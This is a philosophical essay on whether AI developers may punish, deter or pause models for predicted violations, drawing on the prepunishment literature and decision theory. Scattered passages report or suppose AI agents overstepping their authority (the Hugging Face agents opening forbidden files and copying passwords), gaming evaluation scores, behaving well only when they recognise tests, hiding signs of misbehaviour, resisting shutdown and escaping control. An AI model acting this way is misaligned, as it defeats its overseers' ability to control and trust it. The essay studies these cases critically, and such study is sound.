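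These cases count against the principle as a general claim about desert, but they offer less support for early punishment. If the soldier backs out, the army can take back the medal with little harm done, but nobody can give Algy back his night in jail. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that people often accept looser standards for rewards than for punishments, because we are more careful about harming people than about benefiting them.

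Some theories of retribution drop the principle entirely. Shelly Kagan describes one on which a person's fortunes over his whole life should match his virtues and vices over that life, so the date of any particular punishment is irrelevant. Patrick Tomlin describes another, on which justice requires the gap between a wrong and its punishment to be as short as possible, whichever comes first. He considers whether the gap is worse when punishment comes first, because it is then a period of unjust punishment and not merely of missing punishment. Kaiserman answers that even if it is, a short period of unjust punishment would be better than never punishing Algy.

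The whole-life view supports early punishment, but if only the totals matter, a man who has had an unusually miserable life might deserve no further burden for a serious crime, because he has already suffered enough. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to think that punishment must respond to the crime, not simply balance it. Kaiserman himself doubts that there are any facts about desert beyond facts about rights, duties and the fair distribution of burdens. But if there are such facts, he sees little reason why they should depend only on the past.

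Daniel Statman traced New's position to a view about moral luck. Suppose two drivers are equally careless, and a child happens to step in front of one of them. People who reject moral luck think both drivers are equally blameworthy, since only chance separates them. They may also think that Algy, once he is set on speeding, is already as blameworthy as he will be after he speeds. Statman argued that New should have gone further, because if bad character is enough to make someone blameworthy, we could punish him before he has formed any bad intention. Statman found a related idea in the Talmud, which discusses punishing a child who has not yet sinned in order to save him from sinning.

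If a bad disposition deserved punishment in itself, that would be very convenient for AI developers, who can test a model's dispositions now but can only forecast what it will do next month. Flagging a model for a bad disposition would then provide evidence that it deserves punishment, not just that it is dangerous. But nearly everyone would do something terrible under enough pressure, so nearly everyone would deserve punishment, including people who will never face that pressure. A model has an additional excuse because someone else chose the training that produced its dispositions, and the developer is a more obvious target for any blame.

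Punishment might also be justified by duties instead of desert. Victor Tadros holds that people who commit serious wrongs acquire a duty to bear certain burdens to protect others from similar wrongs, and that the state may enforce that duty. This view seems to favor waiting until after the offense to punish. Algy has no duty to make up for his speeding until he has sped, so tonight he has only the duty not to speed.

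Kaiserman agrees about the timing of the duty, but thinks that other people may act on it early. He imagines a man who can avoid an attacker's punch only by pulling a bystander into its path. Normally the man may not do that. But if he knows that the bystander, a reliable mafia enforcer, will punch him tomorrow and then leave the country, Kaiserman thinks he may use the enforcer as a shield, even if the enforcer does not yet intend to hit him. Similarly, contract law in many jurisdictions lets a customer sue for the expected loss before a supplier breaks a contract, if the supplier is clearly going to break it.

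The contract rule gives only modest support. The supplier can get his money back if he delivers after all, and some judges explain the rule by saying that a supplier who announces he will not deliver has already broken the contract. The enforcer is a better example, but readers may be thinking of the people he has already hit. If an oracle said the same about a bystander who had never hurt anyone, it would be much harder to agree that the victim could use her as a shield.

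### Knowing what will happen

All these arguments assume that someone knows about the future wrong. Kaiserman thinks such knowledge is fairly ordinary. For example, he knows that a friend who cycles only in good weather will cycle to work tomorrow, because it is going to be sunny. Some philosophers would object that people who act freely could always do something else, but we could always be wrong about the past too. On a common view, we know something if we could not easily have been wrong about it. If Algy has sped on the same road every day for 20 years, and regards speeding as part of who he is, Ben could not easily be wrong that Algy will speed again.

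A 3% forecast is far from certainty for a single task, but the risk grows as tasks accumulate. If each task carries an independent 3% risk, the chance of completing 150 of them without a violation is only about 1%. At 10,000 tasks a day, the model would complete 150 in under half an hour. Its developer could therefore be nearly certain that the model would overstep somewhere, even though any particular instance was 97% likely to do nothing wrong. Whether the evidence is good enough for punishment depends on whether the developer proposes to punish the instance or the weights.

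Courts are also wary of some evidence even when it makes guilt very likely. Suppose that either Alan or Beatrice committed a murder, and men committed 95% of past murders. A court should not convict Alan on that basis, although it might convict him on the word of an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time. Roy Sorensen explains the difference by requiring that the crime cause the verdict. The murder caused the eyewitness to report what he saw, but it did not cause the statistic. Since causes come before their effects, a verdict on a future crime could never meet this requirement.

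Kaiserman considers it too strict to require that the crime cause the evidence. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she intends to kill someone, and the victim is killed the next day. The killing did not cause the friend's testimony, but a court may still use it because the woman's intention caused both her statement and the killing. If a common cause is enough, evidence from AI tests is better than the statistic about Alan, since the same weights produce the model's behavior in tests and in use. But this shows only that test results are the right kind of evidence. They can still be misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

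It is also odd to know that a crime will happen while deciding whether to stop it. If Ben can jail Algy for one night, he can presumably hold him for another day and prevent the speeding. While Ben is considering that, he does not know that Algy will speed. Kaiserman replies that prevention might be excessive. If Algy will speed whenever he gets out, Ben could stop him only by jailing him for life or watching him constantly. Ben decides against doing so, and therefore comes to know that Algy will speed.

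AI developers can rarely say that preventing a predicted violation would be disproportionate. Pausing a model as punishment means switching it off, and a model that is off cannot commit violations. Keeping it off may be expensive, but it is seldom as disproportionate as jailing someone for life to prevent speeding. A developer that claims to know the violations will happen must therefore also have decided to let them happen.

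### If the future is fixed

Smilansky later argued, in *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007), that compatibilists have no principled way to resist prepunishment, and so might not be able to use his own objection to it. Compatibilists believe that people can act freely and deserve blame even if determinism is true, that is, even if earlier causes fix everything they do. Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*, summarizes his reasoning before rejecting it. If determinism is true and we can predict everything, we can know that someone will freely commit a crime next week. Compatibilists say that he will be responsible for it, and there is no point waiting to see whether he changes his mind, because we know that he won't.

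A developer can sometimes predict exactly what a language model will do by running a copy of it. A model's output depends on its weights, its input and some random draws. If the developer fixes the random draws, and the hardware does the arithmetic the same way each time, the same input will produce the same output. The developer could copy the model tonight, give the copy the exact task that a customer will submit tomorrow, and watch it open a forbidden file. The original would also open the file tomorrow, even if the developer paused it overnight as a punishment and restarted it unchanged in the morning. Jail, by contrast, might leave Algy angry or chastened, and so change what he does.

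Even if a model is deterministic, developers usually do not have tomorrow's inputs, which is why their forecasts are rates such as 3%. Reliable knowledge of the future would also raise the problem of prepunishment without determinism. Lake imagines that nothing causes Algy's free decision to speed, but that a time traveler tells Ben about it. Waiting for Algy to change his mind would be just as pointless as if his decision were determined. Anyone who believes that there are facts about future choices, and that we could learn them, has to deal with prepunishment, whether or not they are a compatibilist.

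The most direct reply comes from Robinson (2010), in *A compatibilist-friendly rejection of prepunishment*. Smilansky had assumed that, for a compatibilist, whether a person has committed the crime yet is merely a matter of timing. Robinson sees no reason for compatibilists to agree. They can say, as most people do, that it is wrong to punish someone for a crime he has not committed. One possible explanation is that punishing someone for a crime treats him as guilty of it, and he is guilty only once he has committed it. Even if the future is fixed and the developer knows from the copy's output exactly what the original will do, the original has not yet done it.

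New would complain that this repeats the premise he challenged. That is fair if the aim is to refute New, but Robinson only needs to show that compatibilists can hold the premise as consistently as anyone else. Wringe (2012), in *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism*, gives them a further reason to hold it. He argues that if punishment is a way of communicating with an offender about his wrong, we can explain what is wrong with prepunishment without assuming that determinism is false. Kaiserman is unconvinced, because people can regret what they are about to do. Stephen Kearns objected to Smilansky that prepunishment is so bizarre that almost anyone can resist it. According to Lake, Smilansky (2008), in *Prepunishment for compatibilists*, insisted that waiting is pointless once we are certain.

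### When the wrong never happens

New and Kaiserman both defend punishing people in advance for crimes they will actually commit. In one example, Ben jails Algy overnight for speeding that Algy commits the next morning, after his release. The jailing is not meant to prevent the speeding, because if it did, there would be no offence to punish. Kaiserman says that detaining people to prevent a crime may be justified, but that it needs a different justification.

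Other writers use the word "prepunishment" more loosely, for burdens that stop the crime. Greene uses it this way for the case of John, whom the police arrest before he can kill Joan. Beebee also means intervention when she defends the common-sense appeal of laws that let prosecutors act on reasonable beliefs about what would otherwise happen. These laws may be good, but John never murders Joan, so he cannot deserve punishment for murdering her, even on Kaiserman's generous view of when people can deserve things. If he deserves punishment, it is for the steps he took toward killing her.

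Suppose the developer in the invented case pauses its model on Monday, and a defender of retribution, following Kaiserman, calls the pause an advance punishment for violations the model will commit. By Friday, retraining has worked, and the model will not commit them. The pause was therefore never a deserved punishment for those violations, even if everyone believed on Monday that it was. Likewise, the soldier who backs out of his mission never deserved his medal.

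Retribution requires a wrong that the model has committed or will commit. The defender might say that the model would have overstepped without retraining, but that only justifies retraining it. Similarly, a person who would have become a thief if his parents had raised him badly does not deserve prison. The advance punishment would be deserved only if the developer restarted the model unchanged and let it commit its 300 violations a day, which no sensible developer would do to justify a pause.

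Retraining may also succeed only partly. If it reduces the rate from 3% to 0.3% and the developer releases the model knowing that about 30 violations a day will remain, an earlier pause could in principle be punishment for those violations. But Kaiserman's arguments clearly support prepunishment only when we know both that the person will commit the crime and that we will not be able to justifiably punish him afterwards. AI systems tend to meet only one of these conditions. The developer can be sure that the weights will produce violations, but it can wait to punish them because the weights will still exist afterwards. An instance may finish its task and disappear before anyone can respond, as many did after the attack on Hugging Face, but the developer cannot know in advance which instances will misbehave.

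A stronger argument for retribution rests on what the model did in the tests. If the model believed that it was opening a real colleague's files, it may already have done something wrong, and retraining would not change that. If a model can deserve punishment at all, the pause could then be ordinary punishment for that act, rather than for a predicted one.

### Whether an AI system can deserve anything

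Many people want to punish machines, including the participants in the 2020 study who doubted that punishment would achieve retribution. The philosopher John Danaher has called the resulting problem a retribution gap. When a robot causes harm, people look for someone to blame, but the robot is not a suitable target, and its makers and users may have done nothing to deserve such blame. One danger is that people will scapegoat whoever is nearest.

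Abbott and Sarch look for a legal way to fill the gap. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that an artist supplied with $100 in bitcoin a week to spend in an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. Prosecutors could have charged the people behind that program. In what Abbott and Sarch call a Hard AI Crime, no identifiable person is criminally to blame. For example, two competent programmers might write separate parts of a self-driving car's software that interact in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, causing the car to deliberately hit people in striped shirts.

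The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy thinks the law could convict an AI system. Abbott and Sarch quote his view that any entity, human, corporate or artificial, can be criminally liable if it meets all the requirements of an offence. He relies heavily on the comparison with companies, which courts already convict. Hallevy (2014), in *Punishibility of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, cites an American judge who reasoned in 1988 that a marshal could imprison a company by seizing its property or restricting its business. Someone could restrain an AI system in a similar way. But the marshal said he regularly restrained companies for the bankruptcy court, where nobody needs to have committed a crime, so the fact that an entity can be restrained does not show that it deserves to be.

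Most crimes require a state of mind, such as intention or knowledge, which makes it difficult to convict an AI system. Abbott and Sarch offer three possible solutions. Courts could attribute the intentions of developers or users to the system, as they attribute employees' intentions to a company, but in a Hard AI Crime there may be no guilty intentions to attribute. Legislators could create offences for AI that require no state of mind, but this might weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express. Courts could also look for states in the system that function as intention or knowledge does in humans.

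The agents of 2026 fit the third way better than the systems that Abbott and Sarch had in mind in 2019. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a system acts with the purpose of causing a result if it monitors its situation and adjusts its behavior to make that result more likely, and that it is criminally culpable if it can take account of people's interests and the law but acts in a way that gives them too little weight. Under these tests, there would be a fairly strong case against the agents at Hugging Face that worked around obstacles and continued after noting that they had no authority.

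It would have established culpability in a legal sense, and Abbott and Sarch say they do not claim that AI has genuine moral responsibility. They think legal culpability should depend on what conduct shows, without looking closely at private motives. That may be a good rule for courts, but retribution requires that the offender really deserve the burden, and a legal fiction cannot make someone deserve it.

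They argue that punishing a machine for an offence that requires no guilty mind would not be unjust, because AI systems are not conscious and have no interests, so the desert constraint does not protect them. If they are right, it is hard to see how a pause could burden an AI system. They reply that Hart requires only something *normally* considered unpleasant. The mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison, and Norway still punished him. An AI system may also have interests in the thin sense that a plant does, because some things help it function and others damage it. But Feinberg denied that plants have interests in the full sense, since they have no beliefs or desires, and most of us don't think that pruning a rose gives it a punishment it deserves.

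Retribution against AI is therefore hard to defend whether or not the system has interests that matter. If it has none, punishment cannot wrong it, but it also cannot impose the loss that retribution requires. If it does have such interests, pausing it may be a real burden. The desert constraint would then apply to the system as well, so the developer would need to show that it was guilty, and a forecast would not be enough.

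Another objection is that condemning something that cannot understand condemnation seems pointless. We do not punish babies, and Kaiserman thinks it would be just as repugnant to punish an old man who had lost all memory of his crimes and could no longer feel remorse. It is hard to say whether language models can understand condemnation. Unlike a baby, a model can explain why an act was wrong, apologize for it and promise to do better, but it may do so because it has learned how people respond to blame. A new instance usually has no memory of what another instance did, though like the old man, it could read the record and agree that someone had acted wrongly.

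A pause is also an odd way to convey the message, because a model cannot take in anything while it is switched off. The developer could explain its reasons before or after the pause, but the model would not think about them during it.

Christina Mulligan, whom Abbott and Sarch discuss, argues that taking revenge on a robot may give its victims psychological satisfaction. Abbott and Sarch agree that this could be a benefit, but cite David Lewis's warning that if it is unjust for people to demand blood, it is unjust for the law to satisfy them. The victims' satisfaction would be a good effect of the punishment, but it would not show that the machine deserved it. When the misbehavior is only predicted, there are also no victims yet to satisfy.

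Abbott and Sarch oppose punishing AI, although they think a coherent case can be made for it. Punishing AI would require radical changes to criminal law, might harm innocent owners and users, and could encourage people to think of AI systems as responsible actors with rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and perhaps expanded civil liability, so that victims can recover their losses without anyone having to decide what an AI deserves.

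## Deterrence by threats that respond to predictions

A defender of deterrence wants fewer violations and can set aside what an AI system deserves. A threat can reduce violations before anyone has done wrong. A shopkeeper who puts up a sign saying that he prosecutes thieves hopes never to prosecute one. Desert may limit whom he can punish, but his threat can work even if no one has stolen anything. Deterrence therefore seems easy to base on predictions.

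Philosophers who wrote about prepunishment mostly assumed that it could deter offences. New thought that a penalty might deter potential offenders whether it came before or after the offence, and Smilansky, who considered the practice unjust, allowed that it might be useful. Greene (2021) disputes this assumption in *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, arguing that if the authorities punish people in advance for what they are going to do, the threat gives those people no reason to refrain when the time comes.

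### The vault at MegaTech

Greene imagines a company called MegaTech that has laid off its payroll staff. Every Friday, employees go into the vaults and take their own salaries. To prevent theft, predictors work out on Monday who would steal on Friday, and the company fires those people. The predictions are accurate enough to establish beyond reasonable doubt that a particular employee would steal.

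Suppose Ruth, a MegaTech employee, still has her job on Friday and is alone in the vault, where nobody would notice if she took too much. She would accept a small risk of punishment, but she would leave the money alone if she thought the company would probably catch her. MegaTech fires people on Mondays, and nothing she does on Friday can change what happened on Monday. She would therefore take the money. The predictors can work this out too, so in fact Ruth lost her job on Monday. She may truthfully protest that she had no plan to steal.

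A different punishment would not help. If MegaTech gave predicted thieves half a dozen lashes on Monday and let them keep working, they would still have nothing more to fear on Friday. Punishing only people who already intend to steal would not help either. Greene compares that rule to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers you a fortune if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You have a reason to form the intention, but once you have the money you have no reason to drink the toxin. Likewise, Ruth would have a reason on Monday not to intend to steal, but no reason on Friday not to steal. Even a system of postpunishment that caught only a few thieves would give her more reason not to steal, though perhaps not enough.

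The change does not affect everyone. Greene distinguishes people by how they respond to ordinary threats of postpunishment. Willingly compliant people would obey the law without a threat, and noncompliant people break it anyway. Grudgingly compliant people, like Ruth, obey only because of the threat. If prepunishment replaces postpunishment, it removes the threat that kept them honest, and the predictors then catch them. MegaTech ends up firing everyone who would steal if they could get away with it, including people who would have worked for years under the old rules without stealing.

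Milevski (2014), in *The Utilitarian Justification of Prepunishment*, is more optimistic. He calls prepunishment "strong" when the authorities know how long to detain each would-be offender so that the crime never happens, and he thinks this would be a perfect system of crime prevention. Greene answers that convictions would rise sharply. Both could be right, because jailing everyone who would otherwise commit a crime would prevent all crime. But jail would then be preventing crime by incapacitating people, not by threatening them. Milevski says that the strong form is not really punishment, and he admits that it might mean detaining someone for a very long time to prevent a minor offence.

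A developer would make MegaTech's mistake if it stopped checking a model's work and relied on tests before release instead. A model that behaves well only because someone checks its work would then lose its reason to behave well, and good tests would flag the model.

If MegaTech warns them in time, grudging employees can escape the threat by quitting, coming to prefer honesty even when theft is safe, or arranging never to get the chance to steal. Greene also considers a version of John who would kill Joan only if he had a gun. John can avoid jail by not buying one if the authorities make their prediction only after a purchase, but not if they make it before he decides whether to buy. Greene therefore proposes that nobody should face prepunishment until they have taken a substantial step towards the crime, as in the law of attempts. Similarly, a developer could stop an agent only once it had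 copied a password that it didn't need. An agent that wanted to keep running would then have a reason not to copy the password, even if it knew that nobody would look at what it did afterwards.

### Punishing some people early and others late

MegaTech could also both fire the would-be thieves it detects on Monday and punish any actual thieves it detects after Friday. Greene compares three such mixed systems.

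| Chance of detection on Monday | Chance of detection after the theft | Overall chance of punishment | Risk that a thief faces on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 82% | 80% |

The overall figure is the share of people the company catches early plus the share it catches later. In the middle row, the company catches 80% on Monday and a tenth of the remaining 20% afterwards, for a total of 82%. The last row has the same total, but the two rows give Ruth very different incentives. In the middle row, if she isn't caught on Monday, she faces only a 10% risk on Friday, so she steals. In the last row, the later risk is 80%, so she doesn't steal, and the predictors have no theft to predict.

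Better prediction can therefore make things worse for people like Ruth if later detection does not keep up. Greene recommends keeping postpunishment much more credible than prepunishment. He accepts that the harm prevented might still outweigh the harm done by punishing so many grudging people, but we would need to know how common they are and how easily they could bind themselves to decide that.

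Kaiserman thinks prepunishment can deter after all. He sorts the people who commit some crime, such as murder, into four groups, and lets a would-be murderer estimate the probability that he belongs to each:

- p1: the police could convict him before the crime or after it.
- p2: they could convict him only before.
- p3: they could convict him only after.
- p4: they could not convict him at all.

If the law permits only postpunishment, he expects punishment with probability p1 + p3. If the police may also prepunish people, but only those in the second group, who would otherwise escape, the probability he expects in advance rises to p1 + p2 + p3. Once his finger is on the trigger, he knows he is not in the second group because nobody has punished him yet. His estimate then falls to (p1 + p3)/(p1 + p3 + p4), which is still higher than p1 + p3. With invented values of 20%, 30%, 20% and 30% for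 p1 to p4, the three probabilities are 40%, 70% and about 57%.

This result differs from the MegaTech case because the two philosophers give the authorities different rules. MegaTech fires everyone it can predict, while Kaiserman's police spare anyone they could punish later. In the system with 80% early and 10% late detection, if the two are independent, 8% of would-be offenders can be detected at both stages, 72% only early, 2% only late and 18% at neither. MegaTech removes the first two groups, which leaves 20% of would-be offenders, and it will catch a tenth of them later. If it removed only the second group, 28% would be left and it could catch about 36% of them. Under both rules, everything an offender still has to fear on Friday comes from postpunishment. He learns from prepunishment only how likely he is to be someone the police can catch later.

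Kaiserman points out that a letter could deter people as well as a jail term does. The police could write to everyone in the second group, telling them that they are going to commit a crime and get away with it. Anyone on the verge of murder who had not received a letter would raise his estimate of the chance of being punished just as much as if the police had jailed the second group. The letter would reassure its recipients, but the police already know that they will commit their crimes, so there was no point in trying to deter them. Deterring people at the last moment therefore cannot justify the jail term, because a harmless letter would work as well.

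His remaining argument is that a higher chance of punishment also affects earlier choices. A person who expects punishment with probability 70% instead of 40% has a stronger reason not to join a conspiracy, keep bad company or let a resentment grow, and parents and teachers have a stronger reason to keep a child out of trouble. This seems right, but the policy has this effect only if people know about it while they can still change course.

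The letter has a simple counterpart for AI. If a developer held back only the models whose violations it could not detect later, any running model could infer that someone could check its work. The developer could also just tell the model about the checks.

### When someone has already predicted the choice

Ruth assumes that it makes no sense on Friday to worry about Monday. Decision theorists have argued about a similar assumption since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In it, a woman can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

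Causal decision theorists choose the act with the best effects. They take both boxes, because the money is already there or not, and taking both gets $1,000 more either way. Evidential decision theorists choose the act they would be happiest to learn they had chosen. They take one box, because people who do so average about $990,000, while people who take both average about $11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend a third view, usually called FDT. They think an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. They compare the woman and the predictor's model of her to two calculators, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but they will give the same answer if both are working. The woman should therefore expect to take both boxes and find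 the million only to the extent that the predictor makes mistakes, so she takes one box.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she can see into both boxes before she chooses. If she sees the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that it is missing, so an evidential reasoner now takes both, as a causal reasoner does. An FDT agent still leaves the $1,000, because agents who would take both boxes usually find the second one empty.

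Derek Parfit's hitchhiker faces the same difficulty. She is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is good at reading people will take her to town only if he believes she will pay him when they arrive. Once she is in town, paying gets her nothing, so causal and evidential reasoners would refuse. The driver can tell, so he leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so she gets the ride.

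Greene notes that prepunishment resembles the transparent Newcomb problem when it lets the crime happen, and Parfit's hitchhiker when it prevents the crime. A developer that declines to deploy a model because it expects violations is like the driver who leaves the hitchhiker behind because he expects him not to pay. The threat of not being deployed could deter an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT), but a causal or evidential reasoner that knew it was already running would ignore it.

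Many causal decision theorists reply that problems like Newcomb's merely reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be unfair, for example if it pays only agents who always pick the alphabetically first option. But Newcomb's predictor pays for the choice itself, however the agent arrives at it, and they see nothing unfair in rewarding or punishing agents for predictions about their actions. That may be a good answer in a dispute about which theory of choice is best, but it does not make such punishment just, because someone may be able to avoid a punishment and still not deserve it.

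A causal reasoner would bind herself to take one box if she could do so *before* the predictor decides, because her promise would cause the predictor to fill the box. The same kind of early commitment could save Ruth.

Whether a threat deters an FDT agent also depends on the kind of evidence behind the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary world in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people both enjoy smoking and develop cancer. Refusing a cigarette would not remove the lesion, so an FDT agent who likes smoking smokes. The lesion is only correlated with her choice, whereas a predictor models the choice itself. A flag could rest on either kind of evidence. When a developer runs a copy of a model on realistic tasks, the copy's choices show what the original would choose, so an FDT agent has a reason to comply. But if the developer held a model back only because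 earlier models in the same line had misbehaved, complying would not improve its chances, so the threat would not deter it.

### An example with numbers

Say that running is worth 40 to a system, on some scale that measures how far it gets what it is after, and that a violation would add 10. The developer predicts what each system would do if deployed. It is right with probability q, and it deploys only the systems that it expects to comply. The calculation needs some further assumptions:

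- A system that the developer holds back gets 0, and nobody punishes violations afterwards.
- The developer is equally accurate about systems that would comply and systems that would violate.
- The system knows the policy and the value of q, and when it is running it knows that it is not in a test.
- An FDT agent judges a way of behaving by its average result over all the predictions the developer might make, and goes on doing so after it finds itself running.

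Once it is running, a causal reasoner compares the 50 it would get from violating with the 40 it would get from complying, and violates. An evidential reasoner does the same, because it already knows that the developer let it run. An FDT agent compares the expected payoff of being a system that complies with that of being a system that violates. The developer deploys a compliant system with probability q, so its expected payoff is 40q. A violating system runs only when the developer makes a mistake, so its expected payoff is 50(1 − q). The FDT agent complies if 40q is greater than 50(1 − q), which means that q must be above 5/9, or about 56%.

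When the developer's predictions are 90% accurate, an FDT agent that complies expects 36. Causal and evidential reasoners expect only 5, because the developer usually predicts that they will violate. At 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance, complying yields 20 and violating yields 25, so even an FDT agent violates.

The threshold is only 56% because the violation is worth little to the AI compared with running. If the violation added 360 instead of 10, the developer's predictions would have to be correct about 91% of the time. The threat is therefore least effective against the violations that tempt the AI most, which may well be the ones a developer most wants to prevent.

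The result can also change if predictions are more accurate for violators than for compliers. A very cautious developer might hold back nine out of ten violators, but also nine out of ten systems that would have complied. Complying would then be worth 4 and violating 5, so the threat would fail. Frequent false alarms waste good models and also remove a system's incentive to comply. The threat fails completely against a system that can recognize tests and behaves well only in them, because the developer would deploy it whether or not it was going to violate.

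A causal reasoner might still comply if it couldn't tell whether it was in a test. If it is a simulated copy, its choice causes the developer to deploy the original or hold it back. If it cares whether the original runs, it would be risking 40 to gain 10, so about a one-in-five chance of being the copy would be enough to make it comply. This uncertainty is realistic, since GPT-5.2 judged OpenAI's simulated traffic to be a test about as often as it did real traffic. But a successful model soon handles many more real tasks than simulated ones, so it might reasonably put the chance of being the copy well below one in five.

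A language model can't be expected to follow any of these theories consistently. Its training data probably includes arguments for all three, and what it writes about Newcomb's problem may have little to do with what it does when it finds a password.

### Whom the threat addresses

The pause in the invented case cannot deter the model's predicted violations. If the developer never announced a policy, there was no threat. If it did announce one, the 3% forecast is an estimate of how often the threat would fail. Ordinary punishment has the same limit. Kaiserman points out that punishing someone for a crime, whether before or after it happens, never deters that crime and can only prevent others.

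OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra might influence later models. Greene observes that carrying out a prepunishment gives others evidence that the authorities mean what they say. Reports of the decision may end up in the training data of new systems, which could learn that developers hold back models they expect to misbehave. This would deter a new system only if it applied the lesson to itself and cared about being released. It might instead learn to hide whatever had given the earlier model away.

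Developers are much easier to deter. A company decides how carefully to train a model months before anyone tests the finished product, so its decision comes before the prediction and can affect it. If a regulator bars models that fail a good test, the company has a reason to train carefully, just as John has a reason not to buy a gun when the prediction comes after the purchase. This reasoning doesn't require an unusual decision theory. Like the parents and teachers Kaiserman describes, the company shapes whoever will face the test, and it certainly cares about money.

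A threat against an AI developer has to come from someone else, such as a regulator, a court or its customers. A developer that pauses its own model is not threatening itself, though the pause may serve as a warning to its engineers, who will not want another year's work shelved.

### Agents that count the cost

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, want to deter AI systems directly. Their main example is a trading agent whose owner tells it to maximize profits. It learns that it can make more money by manipulating the market, perhaps by misleading other traders with orders it means to cancel. If nobody intended or could have foreseen the manipulation, it is what Abbott and Sarch call a Hard AI Crime.

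Nerantzi and Sartor think the debate about blame has reached a dead end. Lawyers can weaken criminal law's central requirement of culpability, or they can leave AI misbehavior to civil and administrative penalties that may be too small to deter it. They propose a separate system of penalties for AI that would aim only at deterrence.

The idea comes from economists, who have long assumed that criminals offend when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Critics say that real people are not so rational, and that it is wrong to use a person merely as a means of deterring others. Nerantzi and Sartor answer that designers build AI agents to be rational optimizers, and that such agents have no moral rights. They call such an agent a *machina economica*. It has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and it picks the action with the highest expected value. If manipulation would earn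 it 100 and it expects to be caught one time in five, any penalty above 500 makes the expected penalty larger than the gain.

This threat avoids Ruth's problem because the penalty comes after the act, and a causal reasoner would take it into account. The penalty requires an actual wrong, although the threat does not. The argument is weaker on rights. If Bradley and Saad are correct that we cannot rule out that some AI systems are moral patients, designers cannot assume that using such a system to deter others is harmless.

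Someone also has to make the agent count the penalty, since a fine of 500 won't deter an agent whose utility function doesn't include fines. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law describes a research project that would build an "AI deterrence formula" into agents in advance, and would punish only the people who fail to install it or who delegate to their agents carelessly. But a designer who can make an agent count manipulation as a loss of 500 can often make it avoid manipulation altogether. Nerantzi and Sartor recognize that designers might build agents whose overriding goal is to obey the law, but they think it still makes sense to plan for agents that obey only when obeying serves their goals.

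Agents built on language models are harder to fit into this scheme because they usually have no explicit utility function that a fine could be added to. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment would deter them. They may not mind a bad reputation either. He adds that many of their failures come from a lack of competence, and a threat cannot make a customer service agent give a correct answer it does not know.

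Kolt thinks giving agents something to lose might backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. This is a serious objection to using pauses as a deterrent, because the more an agent minds being paused, the more reason it has to prevent it.

Still, an agent can have something to lose even if it does not care about itself. METR's investigators thought that the agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly wanted to find out how their test calculated scores. An agent that pursues a score might well respond to a rule that any result it gets by exceeding its authority counts for nothing. This could work even if the agent did not fear being paused, so the developer would not have to give it a desire to keep running. But the rule would depend on someone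 discovering the violation, and it would not deter an agent that wanted the forbidden files for another reason.

Writing about national defense in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) consider an AI system that has escaped human control and can copy itself and secure its own computing power. They argue that deterrence relies on an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behavior to avoid punishment, and that such a system is unlikely to respond this way. Even if it did, a threat also needs someone who can carry it out, and a developer could hardly threaten to pause a system it could no longer switch off.

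### A credible policy and an agent that responds

Deterrence can work before any wrong has been committed, but only if agents have reason to believe the policy and change their choices because of it. The developer in the invented case can make its policy credible by announcing it before the tests and then sticking to it. To find out whether the model responds, the developer could run the same long tasks twice, once with the usual instructions and once with an added warning that the developer pauses models it expects to overstep. The first run should include a reminder of the rules without the threat, to make sure that the model isn't just reacting to being reminded.

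If violations fall from 3% to 1% only when the threat is present, the threat deters the model to some extent, whatever the explanation. The developer should then also test a warning that it will check the work afterwards and discard the results of any task in which the model overstepped. That threat could work on causal, evidential and FDT agents, as long as they care about the results. If neither warning reduces violations, keeping the model switched off for longer will not deter it, and the developer must either show that the pause would deter someone else or justify it on other grounds.

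## Incapacitation by restriction and pause

Pausing a model stops it from opening anyone's files, even if the pause has no deterrent effect. Incapacitation works equally well whether the system would hate being switched off or has no preferences, so a developer that relies on it can ignore most of the difficulties about what the system wants and how it reasons.

Developers mostly remove a model's opportunities to do harm rather than its ability to do it. They can cut off its internet access, withhold passwords, limit it to short tasks or have a person approve every risky step. A pause removes every opportunity because the model isn't running.

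The definition of incapacitation does not require a past wrong. A locked door keeps out people who have never burgled anything as well as burglars. But confining someone is much worse than keeping him out of a place, and many judges and philosophers think a person must have done something wrong before anyone may confine him as dangerous. If they are right, the requirement is a moral one, and incapacitating an innocent person would be possible but usually wrong.

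### The argument from danger

Health officials who quarantine a traveler claim only that he may carry a deadly infection, and that other people could die if he takes the train home. The general argument behind quarantine has four steps:

1. People have a strong claim to protection from serious harm.
2. Sometimes nothing will protect them except a restriction on someone dangerous.
3. That person's claim to liberty is strong but not absolute, and a great enough danger to others outweighs it.
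4. So an authority may sometimes restrict a dangerous person, whether or not he has done anything wrong.

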